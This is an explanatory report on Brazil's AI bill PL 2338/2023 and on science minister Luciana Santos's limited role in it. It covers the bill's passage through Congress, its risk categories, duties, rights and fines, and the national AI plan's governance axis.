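# Luciana Santos on AI regulation and Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023

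## Who is Luciana Santos, and where does Brazil's AI bill stand?

Luciana Santos is a Brazilian engineer and politician who has been Minister of Science, Technology and Innovation since 1 January 2023, under President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. She is the first woman to run the ministry (MCTI, from its Portuguese initials). Born in Recife in 1965, she earned a degree in electrical engineering at the Federal University of Pernambuco and made her career in that state, as a state deputy, mayor of Olinda for two terms, federal deputy from 2011 to 2018 and then vice-governor. She has also led the Communist Party of Brazil (PCdoB), a small party allied to Lula, since 2015, although *Arquivos Luciana Santos*, her author page on the left-wing news site Vermelho, lists her as president on leave.

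During her time in office, Brazil has been trying to pass a general law on artificial intelligence, PL 2338/2023 ("PL" stands for *projeto de lei*, or bill). The bill would impose stricter requirements on uses of AI that could do more harm. The Senate passed it in December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, had not voted on it as of early December 2026, so Brazil has no general AI law. Santos did not write the bill and has no vote on it.

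### What a science minister can do about a law

Brazilian ministers cannot introduce ordinary bills. Under the Constitution, only members and committees of Congress, the president, the higher courts, the prosecutor-general, and citizens who collect enough signatures can do so. If MCTI wants a law, it has to persuade the president to send the draft to Congress.

Short of that, the ministry can advise on a bill and bargain with its rapporteur, the legislator who writes the report on the bill and proposes the text for the vote. After Congress passes a bill, ministries also advise the president on what to sign and what to veto. A science ministry like MCTI probably has the most influence through its spending. It funds research, computing and training, and it coordinated the 2024 national AI plan, a programme of spending and actions that has no force of law.

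The ministry cannot create new obligations for people outside government. Under the Constitution, only a law can require people to do something or refrain from it, and a minister's instructions may only carry out existing laws. A general duty on companies to assess their AI systems, enforced by fines, would therefore need an act of Congress. In urgent cases, however, the president can issue a provisional measure, which has the force of law immediately but lapses unless Congress approves it within 60 days, a period that can be extended once. Only the president may propose a bill that creates federal agencies, so a senator's bill that sets up new regulatory structures is open to challenge on that ground.

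### How a bill that starts in the Senate becomes law

A Senate bill goes first to a committee, whose chair picks a rapporteur. The rapporteur can recommend the bill unchanged, amend it, or replace it with a substitute text (*substitutivo*). The committee votes on the rapporteur's report and then, for a bill this important, the full Senate votes.

The bill then goes to the Chamber of Deputies, which reviews it with its own committee and rapporteur. If the deputies approve the Senate's text unchanged, it goes to the president. If they reject it, the bill fails. If they amend it, it returns to the Senate, where senators can accept or reject the Chamber's changes but cannot write new ones. Even when the Chamber has replaced the whole text, the Senate's rules treat the replacement as a series of amendments and let senators vote on it piece by piece.

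The president has 15 working days to sign the bill or to veto all or part of it. If the president does neither, the bill is treated as signed. Congress can override a veto in a joint session by an absolute majority of deputies and of senators.

The house where a bill began decides its final wording, subject to a veto. PL 2338/2023 began in the Senate, so if the Chamber rewrites it without an understanding with the senators, they can restore much of what they passed in 2024. This rule partly explains the delays of 2026.

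### The Senate, 2022 to 2024

A commission of eighteen jurists wrote the first draft of PL 2338/2023. The Senate set up the commission in 2022 to combine several earlier AI bills into a single text. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur. The commission delivered its draft that December. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, filed it as a bill under his own name on 3 May 2023, according to the official log of its passage, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023).

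On 16 August 2023 the Senate joined the bill to five others on the same subject, the oldest from 2019, and sent them all to a temporary committee on AI under Senator Carlos Viana. Eduardo Gomes became rapporteur a week later. The committee held ten public hearings between 17 October and 1 November, and four more in 2024. Mendes spoke at the first, which was on the jurists' report. Speakers at the hearings included officials from the presidency's communications secretariat, the Justice Ministry, the telecoms regulator and the national data protection authority (ANPD).

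None of the hearing speakers in the log is listed under Santos's ministry. Two came from bodies connected to it: the director of the National Laboratory for Scientific Computing, which is one of the ministry's research units, and Renata Mielli, coordinator of the Internet Steering Committee, a post that belongs to the ministry's representative on that committee. The list is a poor guide to who influenced the text, because ministries do much of their bargaining in rapporteurs' offices. Marcos Pontes, an astronaut who ran the ministry under President Jair Bolsonaro and is now a senator, filed the first amendment to the bill in November 2023, a complete replacement text.

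Getting the bill out of committee took most of 2024. Gomes filed his report on 7 June. The committee scheduled it for 12 June, then cancelled the meeting. On 18 June Gomes presented a new version, two senators asked for time to study it, and the committee voted for more hearings. He read out another revision on 4 July. Senator Marcos Rogério submitted two requests for postponement, and on 9 July the committee put the matter off again. Apart from a September hearing on self-regulation, little then happened until 28 November, when Gomes read a further version. A meeting planned for 3 December was also postponed, and the committee approved the report on 5 December.

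The bill's text kept changing during these months, so they were not merely a period of obstruction. In his June report, Gomes considered six amendments and accepted one in full. By December, senators had filed 198, and he accepted 27 in full and parts of more than fifty others, according to the Senado Federal's log. Lobbies on several sides were behind much of the change, which altered the duties the bill would impose.

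The full Senate agreed to treat the bill as urgent on the same day as the committee vote, and passed it on 10 December 2024. It used a symbolic vote, in which the presiding officer asks those in favour to stay as they are, announces the result without a roll call, and lets dissenters put their names on record. The four recorded dissenters were Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta. Gomes recommended against all 31 floor amendments that their sponsors had not withdrawn, and the parties dropped their requests for separate votes on particular points. The symbolic vote is good evidence that the party leaders had a deal, but much weaker evidence of how many senators supported the bill, since nobody counted them.

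The Senate then took more than three months to send the approved text across. It went to the Chamber on 17 March 2025.

### The Chamber, 2025 to 2026

The Chamber set up a special committee for the bill in May 2025, so the bill did not have to go through the standing committees one after another. The rapporteur is Aguinaldo Ribeiro, a deputy from Paraíba for the centre-right Progressistas. Besides the Senate's text, he has to review 37 other bills that are attached to PL 2338/2023 and considered together with it.

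On 8 June 2026, PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026) reported that Hugo Motta, the Speaker of the Chamber, wanted the special committee to vote on the bill by 9 June and the full house by the end of the month. The next day, Motta ruled out a vote that week. Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* noted that Ribeiro's report was still unfinished. Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reported that Motta had also made progress conditional on prior talks with the Senate.

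The unfinished report alone might have delayed the bill by a few weeks. The condition about the Senate was the more serious obstacle. It makes sense because the Senate has the last word, and a Speaker gains very little by using political influence to pass a text that senators then undo.

By mid-July, Congress had postponed the vote until after the October general election. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) described the result for companies as a regulatory vacuum, except for the Superior Electoral Court's strict rules for the 2026 campaign, which applied immediately. PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) reported in August that Ribeiro was still raising the subject during the campaign, but the bill did not advance.

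Lula won a fourth term, and voters also elected a Congress further to the right, which gave the government a reason to hurry. On 12 November, Verenicz (2026), in *Lula corre contra o tempo para aprovar projetos*, described an effort to pass bills by December, before the new members arrive, focused on online betting, debt renegotiation and the regulation of big technology companies. On 19 November, Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula prioriza regulação da IA e cotas no streaming* (2026) reported that the government had also made AI regulation and quotas for streaming services priorities for the end of the year.

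Priority status does not guarantee a vote, and the calendar is crowded. *Governo ainda tem 8 projetos econômicos para aprovar até dezembro* (Fontes, 2026) reported that on 25 November the government still wanted eight economic bills passed, with less than a month of sessions left before the recess. *Regulação da IA é principal desafio, afirma Aguinaldo Ribeiro* (Borges, 2026) reported that Ribeiro called AI regulation the main challenge at a conference in Brasília on 11 November. He argued for flexible governance mechanisms that can keep up with the technology while keeping human beings at the centre of decisions. On 3 December he was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a panel on the legal side of AI, according to PB Agora's *Nos EUA, Aguinaldo Ribeiro defende Brasil como referência no cenário global* (2026). By 4 December there was no sign of a finished report from him, or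 of a vote in the committee or the full Chamber.

The Chamber could still vote on the bill before the recess. But it seems unlikely to become law by then unless the deputies accept the Senate's text unchanged, since any change would require another Senate vote.

If the year ends without a vote, the bill does not lapse. The Chamber's internal rules shelve most unfinished bills when a legislature ends, but they exempt those that came from the Senate. The special committee, however, is temporary and would dissolve with the legislature. The Chamber that takes office on 1 February 2027 would have to form a new committee or find another route, and it could choose a different rapporteur. That more conservative Chamber would also decide whether to continue nearly two years of committee work.

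### A possible change of minister

Santos may not be in office for any of this. On 2 December 2026 the Estadão news service reported that Lula wants João Campos to head the ministry in the term that begins in January. Campos, the president of the Brazilian Socialist Party (PSB) and a former mayor of Recife, lost the election for governor of Pernambuco in October. According to JC's *Lula quer João Campos no comando de Ciência e Tecnologia* (2026), Lula also plans to strengthen the ministry, having announced that he wants to create a Brazilian AI geared to the country's own priorities. Campos's father, Eduardo, held the same post in Lula's first term.

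This was a reported intention, and no appointment had followed by 4 December, but bargaining was under way. Lula met Campos that week, and Bezerra de Melo (2026) wrote in *João Campos vai à mesa com Lula* that the talks might also give the PSB key ministry posts now controlled by Lula's Workers' Party. The day before, Bezerra de Melo (2026) had reported in *Lula se reúne com PCdoB na semana que vem* that Lula would meet Santos and Nádia Campeão, her party's acting president, the following week.

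Santos herself left the question open. She said in Teresina that the decision was Lula's and that he had agreed to talk to the party after a Mercosur meeting, according to Portal Clube News' *Ministra Luciana Santos diz que Lula decidirá participação do PCdoB* (2026).

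## What would the bill require of people who build and use AI?

PL 2338/2023, as the Senate passed it in December 2024, would sort uses of AI by the harm they could do, ban a few and impose extra duties on a longer list. Other uses would carry few obligations, mainly to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. The law firm Campos Thomaz has put the Senate's text online in English.

In 2021 and 2022, much of Brazil's private sector wanted a law of general principles with no risk categories, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024). Zanatta and Rielli argue that a law without specific rules for dangerous uses would have been ineffective, and that a risk-based approach can favour small firms. Both wrote for Data Privacy Brasil, a research group that helped draft the jurists' text and campaigned for the bill.

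### Who and what it covers

The bill puts duties on developers, distributors and deployers (*aplicadores*). Developers build an AI system or commission one to offer under their own name. Distributors supply it to others. Deployers use it in their own name or for their own benefit. A deployer that substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose counts as a developer.

The bill exempts private, non-economic use by individuals, systems used only for national defence, and services that merely store or carry data. The exemption that matters most to a science ministry covers research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or goes into service. Consumer, data protection, environmental and copyright law still apply to this work, and tests under real conditions must follow the bill. A university could train and test a diagnostic model in the laboratory without meeting the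 bill's new requirements, but a trial on patients would have to comply with them.

### The preliminary assessment

Before launching or using an AI system, a company may carry out a preliminary assessment, in which it does a simplified check of how risky the system is. Pacheco's original 2023 bill required this for every system. The Senate's version makes it voluntary for most systems and treats it as good practice that can reduce a penalty or speed up certification.

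The high-risk duties depend on what a system does, so a company cannot avoid them by skipping the assessment. But without one, regulators will often have no document to start from, although a sector regulator may ask for an assessment and the ANPD can reclassify a system after hearing the company. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025), a coalition of digital rights groups, wants the Chamber to make the assessment compulsory again. It argues that this would not hurt innovation, since the bill already exempts research and testing. That exemption addresses the worry about laboratories better than the worry about paperwork for harmless products already on sale, though a short self-assessment involves little paperwork.

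### Prohibited uses

The excessive-risk category covers systems meant to induce people to behave in ways that damage their own or others' health, safety or fundamental rights, including by exploiting their vulnerabilities. It also covers systems that enable child sexual abuse material or assess people's traits or past behaviour to predict whether they will commit crimes. Public authorities are barred from giving citizens a general score for their social behaviour and using it to decide who gets services, but only where the scoring is "illegitimate or disproportionate", terms that are open to dispute.

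The bill would also ban autonomous weapons. Since it exempts systems used only for national defence, the ban would probably affect police and private security more than the armed forces.

The bill would prohibit live facial recognition and other remote biometric identification in public spaces, with four exceptions. Police could use it to investigate crimes if a judge authorises it; to look for victims and missing people or respond to imminent threats to life; to catch people in the act of crimes that carry more than two years in prison; and to recapture fugitives or enforce arrest warrants. These exceptions are wide, since finding people with outstanding warrants is one of the main reasons police want such cameras.

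### High-risk uses and the duties attached to them

The bill allows twelve kinds of use under extra duties:

- safety devices in critical infrastructure, such as traffic control, water and electricity
- student admissions, decisive academic assessments and monitoring of students
- recruitment, promotion, dismissal and evaluation of workers
- eligibility for essential public and private services
- ranking of emergency calls
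- help for judges in establishing facts and applying the law
- autonomous vehicles in public spaces
- medical diagnosis and procedures
- police searches of large datasets for behavioural patterns
- official judgements of the credibility of evidence, or predictions of offences from profiles
- emotion recognition from biometric data
- border control

Several of these apply only where people's physical safety or health is at significant risk. A system also falls outside the category if it does not influence the decision or performs only a narrow procedural task. Pacheco's original bill also listed credit scoring, but the Senate's text does not. The item on predicting offences is hard to reconcile with the outright ban on crime prediction, and regulators or courts would have to decide which systems fall under each.

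Regulators could add uses to the list based on criteria such as how reversible the damage is, how vulnerable groups are affected and how hard the system is to explain or audit. They would first have to analyse the regulatory impact and hear from the public and the affected industries.

Developers and deployers of high-risk systems must keep documentation, test for reliability and security, log how the system performs and take measures against discriminatory bias. Deployers must also record how much human supervision contributed to the results. The bill's standard is "reasonable efforts" in line with the state of the art, which will mean little until regulators define it.

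The heaviest duty is the algorithmic impact assessment. Whoever puts a high-risk system on the market must set out its risks and benefits for fundamental rights, the measures taken against the risks, and how well those measures work. The assessment starts before launch and continues through the system's life, with updates at least whenever the system changes significantly. Developers must share it with the sector regulator, and its conclusions become public, except for trade secrets. A company that later discovers an unexpected and relevant risk must report it immediately.

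Government bodies must stop using an AI system if they cannot eliminate or substantially reduce the risks that the assessment identifies. The bill has no equivalent automatic rule for private companies.

### General-purpose and generative systems

Developers of general-purpose and generative AI would have to carry out the preliminary assessment. It must consider systemic risk, which the bill defines as possible adverse effects with a significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights. The bill sets no threshold of computing power or number of users, so the ANPD and the other regulators would have a lot of discretion over which models qualify.

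Before selling a model with systemic risk, its developer must describe it, document the tests and the remaining risks, use lawfully collected data and publish a summary of the training data. The developer must also write usable technical documentation and design the system to save energy. These duties also apply to models released under an open-source licence. Systems that generate synthetic images, audio, video or text must mark their output with an identifier of its origin.

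### Rights, liability and copyright

Everyone affected by an AI system, whatever its risk, has a right to know that they are interacting with one, to privacy, and to freedom from unlawful discrimination. People affected by a high-risk system can also ask for an explanation of its decision, recommendation or prediction, contest the result, and have a human review it. The explanation must be free and in plain language. Trade secrets limit what a company has to reveal. Where human supervision of the system is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, alternative safeguards replace it.

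Brazil's data protection law already lets people request a review of decisions made solely by automated means, but it does not guarantee that a human will do the review.

The Senate weakened the liability rules in the original 2023 bill, which made suppliers and operators of high-risk systems liable for damage without proof of fault. The Senate's text leaves consumer cases to the consumer code, where liability is generally strict, and other cases to the Civil Code and special laws. Courts choose the liability regime based on the system's autonomy and degree of risk. A judge must shift the burden of proof to the defendant when the victim is at a disadvantage or when the way the system works makes proof excessively difficult.

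The copyright chapter requires developers to publish a summary of the protected works they used. Rights holders can forbid the use of their works, and developers must pay for the works they use. Research institutions, museums, archives, libraries and schools may mine protected material for non-commercial purposes if they had lawful access to it. Foreign rights holders who live abroad get paid only if their country gives Brazilians equivalent protection.

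### Fines, dates and sandboxes

The maximum fine is R$50 million per violation, and a private company's fine may not exceed 2% of its group's gross revenue in Brazil in the previous year. Presumably the lower limit applies. If so, R$50 million would be the maximum for any company whose group earns more than R$2.5 billion in Brazil, which is a small sum for the largest technology companies. They would probably fear suspension of the system more. Regulators can also issue warnings, publicise violations and prohibit the processing of certain databases. For excessive-risk systems, a fine is mandatory, and a company must also suspend some or all of its activities. Public bodies are exempt from fines but not from the other sanctions.

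Most of the law, including the article on fines, would take effect two years after publication. The bans, the rules for general-purpose AI and most of the copyright chapter would apply after 180 days. For about a year and a half after that, no one could be fined under this law for a banned use.

Companies could also apply to join a regulatory sandbox, where regulators could suspend their own rules for a limited time while a firm develops and tests a product. Small businesses, start-ups and research institutions would get priority. Participants would remain liable for any harm their experiments do to others.

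### Who would enforce it, and the government's second bill

During 2024 the Senate replaced the single central authority in an earlier draft with the SIA, a network in which existing agencies would regulate AI in their own fields, such as Anatel for telecoms, Anvisa for health products and the Central Bank for finance. The ANPD would coordinate these agencies but would not be their superior. It would write the general rules, for instance on how to prepare an impact assessment, and directly regulate any activity that has no agency of its own. A cooperation council with sector authorities and civil society (CRIA) and a committee of scientists (CECIA) would advise.

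The enforcement chapter is open to the constitutional objection that it should have come from the president. The senators tried to avoid this objection by writing that the executive "is authorized" to establish the SIA. Yet other articles create the two advisory bodies outright, give the ANPD new tasks and require the government to fund it within two years. The objection is serious because the Supreme Court has held that a president's signature does not cure this kind of defect. It does not threaten the duties on companies, which Congress can clearly impose.

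Lula sent Congress a separate bill, PL 6237/2025 (Baumert, 2025, *Brazilian president submits new AI governance framework to Congress*). CGI.br (2026), the Internet Steering Committee, confirms in a technical note that the government filed it to avoid a defect of initiative.

The second bill repairs the first but also alters the Senate's arrangements, as Marques Junior (2025) pointed out in *Indicação nº 121/2025*, which reproduced the bill's text for the Institute of Brazilian Lawyers. The bill would place a Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence (CBIA) above the ANPD, made up of the heads of up to five ministries and of the ANPD itself. The council would approve the strategic guidelines that regulators carry out, and could require regulators to open a review of the high-risk list. Sector regulators could also make companies name a qualified technical officer before putting a high-risk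 system on the market, an obligation absent from the Senate's text.

The Senate's text gives the coordinating authority, the ANPD, technical and decision-making autonomy. Putting a council of ministers above it would weaken that autonomy in practice, even if the ANPD kept every formal power. The argument for a council is that ministers answer to an elected president and AI policy involves many departments.

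Three ministers signed the memorandum that accompanies the bill: Esther Dweck (public management), Sidônio Palmeira (communications) and Ricardo Lewandowski (justice). Santos did not sign it, but that is weak evidence of her view, since the memorandum describes the bill as the product of talks among many government bodies. The memorandum does not name the ministries that would sit on the council, so Santos's ministry, MCTI, has no guaranteed seat.

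### An example: screening job applicants

If a supermarket chain with annual revenue of R$400 million buys a tool that ranks CVs and rejects the lowest-scoring applicants, the bill would treat the vendor as the developer and the chain as the deployer. The research exemption would cover the vendor's laboratory work until the tool goes on sale or screens real candidates.

The chain may run a preliminary assessment, and would be wise to do so. The assessment would almost certainly classify the software as high-risk, because recruitment and candidate filtering are on the high-risk list. A program that only schedules interviews would probably not be high-risk, because scheduling is a narrow procedural task. If the vendor added a feature that predicts from personality traits which applicants will steal, the chain could be using a prohibited system, because the ban on crime prediction is not limited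 to the police.

Before launch, the vendor has to test the tool, document it, take measures against bias and give the chain the information it needs. It also has to complete the algorithmic impact assessment and publish the conclusions. The bill assigns that assessment to whoever puts the system on the market but adjusts it to each party's role, so it is less clear how much of the work a chain that only uses the product must do. Either way, the chain must keep its own records, check the results for discrimination and put someone in charge who can understand and overrule the rankings. Hiring has no obvious sector regulator, so the ANPD would probably supervise.

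A rejected job applicant may ask whether AI was involved and why it ranked her low, contest the result, and demand that a person review her application, though none of this entitles her to the job. If she suspects that the AI marks down women or people from certain neighbourhoods, she can go to the regulator or to court, alone or as part of a collective action. A judge may well make the company prove that it did not discriminate.

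The chain could be fined up to 2% of its revenue, or R$8 million, per violation. The regulator could also suspend the tool, and the chain would owe any damages to applicants in addition to the fine. For a retail group with revenue of R$10 billion, 2% would be R$200 million, but the bill would cap the fine at R$50 million.

### What changed under pressure in the Senate

The National Confederation of Industry (CNI), Google and Meta opposed the bill as it neared a vote, according to Brasil de Fato, a left-wing newspaper. The newspaper also described lobbying to widen the exceptions, so that the duties would apply to only a few systems, and to stop regulators from adding new uses to the high-risk list. The second effort failed. Zanatta and Rielli suspect that the federal government may have supported it, but they offer no evidence.

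Industry did better on labour. At CNI's request, Gomes's version of 28 November dropped the safeguards against mass layoffs and the right of workers to take part in impact assessments, both of which unions had wanted. It kept only an instruction to regulators to draw up guidelines with the Labour Ministry. Senator Marcos Rogério tried to remove that too, arguing that such measures create excessive bureaucracy and could hinder adoption, but Gomes refused. Business also sought seats in the SIA for three employers' confederations, through an amendment recorded in Senado Federal's files, but the approved text does not reserve any for them.

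The last dispute was over online content. Gomes removed risks to "information integrity" and the democratic process from the criteria for adding high-risk uses, and cut a requirement that developers of generative AI identify and reduce such risks before launch. He also added an article that leaves content moderation and recommendation to a separate law. His reason was freedom of expression, while those who wanted to keep the passages saw them as a defence against disinformation. Removing them allowed the government and opposition to reach a deal, which made possible the committee's symbolic vote on 5 December. It also benefited the platforms, whose recommendation systems were the obvious candidates to be listed as high-risk later.

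Rogério proposed deleting the copyright chapter because the subject was too complex, but musicians, actors and journalists campaigned for it, and it stayed. By the end, Gomes could cite support from the banks' federation Febraban, the São Paulo industry federation FIESP and the digital rights coalition. Some industry bodies want a law. FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of Minas Gerais, complains in its guide to the bill that the lack of specific rules creates legal uncertainty.

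### What the Chamber may change

Ribeiro has indicated a direction but has not released a text. In June he called for a "living law", one that the authorities can update often, at a forum in Lisbon, according to PB Agora's *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende ‘Lei Viva’ para IA* (2026). The idea is appealing because this bill has already spent more than three years in Congress. The Senate's version is partly such a law, since it lets regulators revise the high-risk list and requires a report to Congress every four years on whether the law needs improving. Going further would mean moving more of the rules from the statute into regulations. That would give more power to whichever body heads the SIA, so the choice between the ANPD and a council of ministers would matter more.

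The bill's copyright rules are also being debated again. In August the Social Communication Council, an advisory body of Congress, debated paying journalists and other producers whose material AI tools use, as Senado Notícias' *Debate sobre IA discute regras sobre remuneração a produtores de conteúdo* (2026) reported. One presentation to the Chamber's special committee, published by the Câmara dos Deputados, proposes nearly the opposite of the Senate's copyright chapter. Under this proposal, the law would assume that training on protected works does not infringe copyright, and infringement would depend only on what a system produces. The proposal comes from one witness, and Ribeiro has not adopted it. If he did, developers would avoid their largest new cost under the bill, and the artists who helped the bill pass the Senate would have little reason to keep supporting it.

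## What does the national AI plan do about regulation?

The Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan (PBIA) contains no rules for companies. One of its five parts deals with regulation, but that part's budget, about R$103 million of the plan's R$23 billion, goes to guides, research and monitoring.

### Who asked for the plan

Lula asked for the plan on 7 March 2024 at a meeting of the National Science and Technology Council (CCT), which brings together ministers, scientists, university heads and business representatives to advise the president. According to Jornal da Chapada (2024), he wanted a feasible AI policy that Brazil could present to the world as "genuinely Guarani", a reference to the Indigenous people. Santos is the council's vice-president, and her ministry led the working group that wrote the plan.

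The work took four months. Hugo Valadares, who directs the ministry's department for digital science and innovation, counted six workshops with 300 participants, more than 30 meetings with individual institutions and 289 proposals from the council in his August 2025 slide deck, *Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial*. The National Confederation of Industry, which opposed the AI bill later that year, had representatives in the working group. Unions and digital rights groups did not, although some civil society organisations attended the workshops.

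The ministry put its proposal to the full council on 29 July 2024, the date on slides from SETAD, the ministry's digital transformation secretariat, titled *PD&I no contexto do PBIA e Ações em curso para fortalecer IA* (2024). Lula received the plan at a national science conference that month. The final version came out in 2025, as LNCC's *Final Version* (2025) noted that June.

### Where the R$23 billion goes

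The final text, MCTI and CGEE's *AI for the Good of All* (2025), puts the total at R$23.03 billion for 2024 to 2028. (CGEE is a research centre that supports the ministry.) Short-term projects in fields such as health and farming get R$435 million. The rest goes to five "axes":

- Axis 1, infrastructure and development (R$5.79 billion), pays for supercomputers, data, research and language models in Portuguese.
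- Axis 2, training (R$1.15 billion), teaches AI at every level from primary school to doctorates and retrains workers.
- Axis 3, public services (R$1.76 billion), brings AI into government and connects the government's databases.
- Axis 4, business innovation (R$13.79 billion), helps companies adopt AI and supports Brazilian data centres, suppliers and start-ups.
- Axis 5, support for regulation and governance (R$103.25 million), pays for guidance and expertise on how to govern AI.

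The governance axis gets about 0.45% of the plan's money. That share is a poor measure of how much the government cares about rules, because writing them costs far less than building supercomputers. A cost table on gov.br, the federal government's website, lists a single AI supercomputer at R$1.8 billion. A better indication is that none of the axis's five actions is about funding the data protection authority (ANPD), which would coordinate enforcement under the bill.

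The headline total also overstates what the government will spend. Valadares's breakdown shows that R$12.72 billion, or 55%, is credit, and about R$1 billion more comes from private companies. Another R$2.9 billion depends on each year's federal budget.

### The governance axis

MCTI and CGEE note that Congress is still debating PL 2338/2023. Until Brazil has a law, they see the task as building public trust, setting standards that suit the country and giving people guidance. Their larger ambition is for Brazil to become a world reference in AI regulation, with a model that other developing countries widely adopt, which seems unlikely to happen before Brazil passes a law.

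The axis has two programmes. The first, on improving the regulatory framework, costs R$40.5 million. Nearly all of that is for a National Center for Algorithmic Transparency and Trustworthy AI, which would study the risks and security of AI systems and make them easier to audit. The remaining R$500,000 is for a series of guides to responsible AI.

The second programme, on governance, costs R$62.8 million. It includes about R$12 million for the Brazilian AI Observatory (Obia), which collects indicators on how Brazil develops and uses AI. About R$25 million goes to a research network to support AI governance, so that Brazil relies less on outside expertise. About R$24 million goes to another network, made up of researchers and technical staff who would strengthen Brazil's part in international debates.

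About R$89 million of the axis's money comes from the national science fund, so this is mostly a research programme about regulation. It could still be valuable if it trains people to do work that regulators will need if the bill passes, such as testing a hiring tool for bias. But the plan has no force of law, so the new centre could not make a company open its systems for inspection.

The axis's stated aims include protecting information integrity, copyright, and work and workers. The plan's final version still lists all three, although the Senate had by then weakened the bill's protections for information integrity and workers. The ministry gave up little by keeping the aims, since they are not binding.

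### The risk method and the missing sandboxes

An earlier draft of the axis, which Santos presented to the council on 23 July 2024, was more ambitious. The council's minutes list seven actions on regulation and governance, and highlight regulatory sandboxes and a method for assessing risk (Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia, 2024).

The final plan has five actions. Risk assessment methods appear only in the description of the first programme, with no action or budget of their own, though the transparency centre would presumably develop them. The axis no longer includes sandboxes. The minutes do not list the seven actions, so it is unclear whether risk assessment methods and sandboxes were the two that the ministry dropped.

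Losing the sandboxes probably matters less than losing a common method for assessing risk, which would be useful now, above all to the government bodies that already run hundreds of AI systems. A sandbox suspends rules, and Brazil has few AI rules to suspend until Congress passes the bill, which has its own sandbox provisions.

### From "regulation" to "support"

In the draft, Axis 5 was called "Regulation and Governance of AI". According to a bracketed note in the minutes, it was later renamed "Support for the Regulatory and Governance Process". The minutes could include the later name because the head of the council's office did not sign them until March 2025. The new name is already in undated slides of the proposal, *IA para o Bem de Todos*, so the ministry probably renamed the axis before it finished the plan.

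Under the old name, a reader could expect the government to make rules through the plan. The new name implies that Congress passes the law and regulators fill in the details, while the ministry contributes studies and expertise. The new name better describes what the ministry can legally do.

The minutes give no reason for the change, although they record complaints about other names. Two speakers questioned the term "pilot actions", which became "immediate impact actions". A representative of community universities wanted to remove the word "business" from Axis 4, but it stayed. No recorded speaker objected to the name of Axis 5, but council members could send in comments until 25 July, so someone may have requested the change in writing.

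Any explanation is therefore an inference. The most likely one is that the ministry wanted to be tactful towards Congress. The Senate's AI committee had postponed its vote on the bill two weeks before the meeting, and a government plan to "regulate" AI might have looked like a rival to the bill. The ministry may also have wanted to avoid a quarrel with other ministries, or simply wanted the name to be accurate. It did not enforce the new name very strictly, since some of Valadares's slides from August 2025 still have the old one.

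Senators make a similar distinction between the plan and the bill. The Senate's science committee evaluated national AI policy in December 2025, with Marcos Pontes, the former science minister, as rapporteur. Senado Federal's *Plano de Trabalho* (2025) describes the PBIA and an earlier strategy from 2021 as the executive's current AI policy, but PL 2338/2023 as the text suited to setting the minimum elements of a national policy.

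### Who runs the plan

The July 2024 draft proposed a higher council, an executive committee and thematic chambers to manage the plan, with regular reviews and progress reports. Two CCT members thought this was too many bodies. One wanted the CCT to serve as the higher council, to avoid a separate council for every technology, and the other thought a single thematic chamber would be enough.

The final plan leaves out all three bodies. Instead, it gives coordination to CIT Digital, an existing committee of ministries that advises the president on digital policy. Santos's ministry leads a working group under CIT Digital that handles routine management. The group monitors the plan, proposes changes and reports once a year to CIT Digital's executive committee and to the CCT.

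Valadares lists fifteen members of this group, all ministries, public funding bodies or similar institutions. Companies and civil society have no seats, even though MCTI and CGEE name participatory governance, including in monitoring, as one of the plan's premises. Scientists and business representatives do at least receive the results through the annual report to the CCT.

The observatory's job is to gather data, and the other bodies' job is to check whether the government carries out its own plan. None of them would supervise companies. Under the bill, the SIA would do that, and its coordinator, the ANPD, is not in the working group. A start-up could therefore receive support under Axis 4 and later be fined by a regulator that has no role in running the plan.

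### Progress since the launch

According to Valadares, by August 2025 the government had delivered or started 31% of the plan's actions and intended to launch another 48% by the end of the year. He listed two results for the governance axis, a guide to generative AI and the observatory, which opened in September 2024. The guide's advice includes keeping sensitive information out of prompts and remembering that answers can mislead.

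The two expert networks were still waiting for the science fund to approve its annual investment plan. Valadares named the transparency centre, which accounts for about two-fifths of the axis's money, as a highlight of the axis, but did not list it among the results or upcoming launches. Most of what the axis was meant to add therefore did not yet exist a year after the launch.

The government announced more AI measures in August 2026. Brasil de Fato's *Governo Lula lança plano brasileiro para inteligência artificial* (2026) described their purpose as expanding Brazil's capacity to develop and use AI, with a focus on technological sovereignty. This purpose is closer to the plan's infrastructure and business axes than to its governance axis.

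### AI inside the federal government

The president can set rules by decree for how federal bodies work, so the government does not need Congress to regulate its own use of AI. The bill's delay therefore does not explain why the executive still had no general policy for its own AI systems in early December 2026.

Monitoring the government's own AI is mainly the job of Esther Dweck's management ministry, not of Santos's ministry, MCTI. The plan sets up a federal AI unit to do this monitoring, which Dweck's Digital Government Secretariat coordinates and in which MCTI has a seat. Cetic.br, a research centre linked to the Internet Steering Committee, points out that the unit belongs to Axis 3, on public services. The unit is therefore outside the plan's governance axis.

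Use of AI has grown faster than the rules for it. The plan cites a 2023 survey in which just over 30% of federal and state bodies used AI. By July 2026 the share was 59%, according to Jornal de Brasília's *IA já está em 59% dos órgãos públicos federais e estaduais* (2026).

On 23 November 2026 Dweck said that 78 federal bodies were running more than 300 AI systems, up from 182 in 2025, and that another 600 were in development. *Governo já opera mais de 300 sistemas de IA* (Queiroz, 2026) reported that Dweck also promised a general governance policy that would cover common guidelines, risk reduction, the work of the AI unit, ethical assessment and a shared catalogue of systems.

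Federal bodies must already follow the data protection law and information security rules, and Dweck's ministry adopted an AI policy for itself in April. But in 2025 only 44 bodies had their own AI guidelines, and Dweck gave no newer figure. Queiroz noted that Dweck also did not say whether risk assessments would be compulsory, whether the policy would cover systems already in use, or what would happen to bodies that ignored it.

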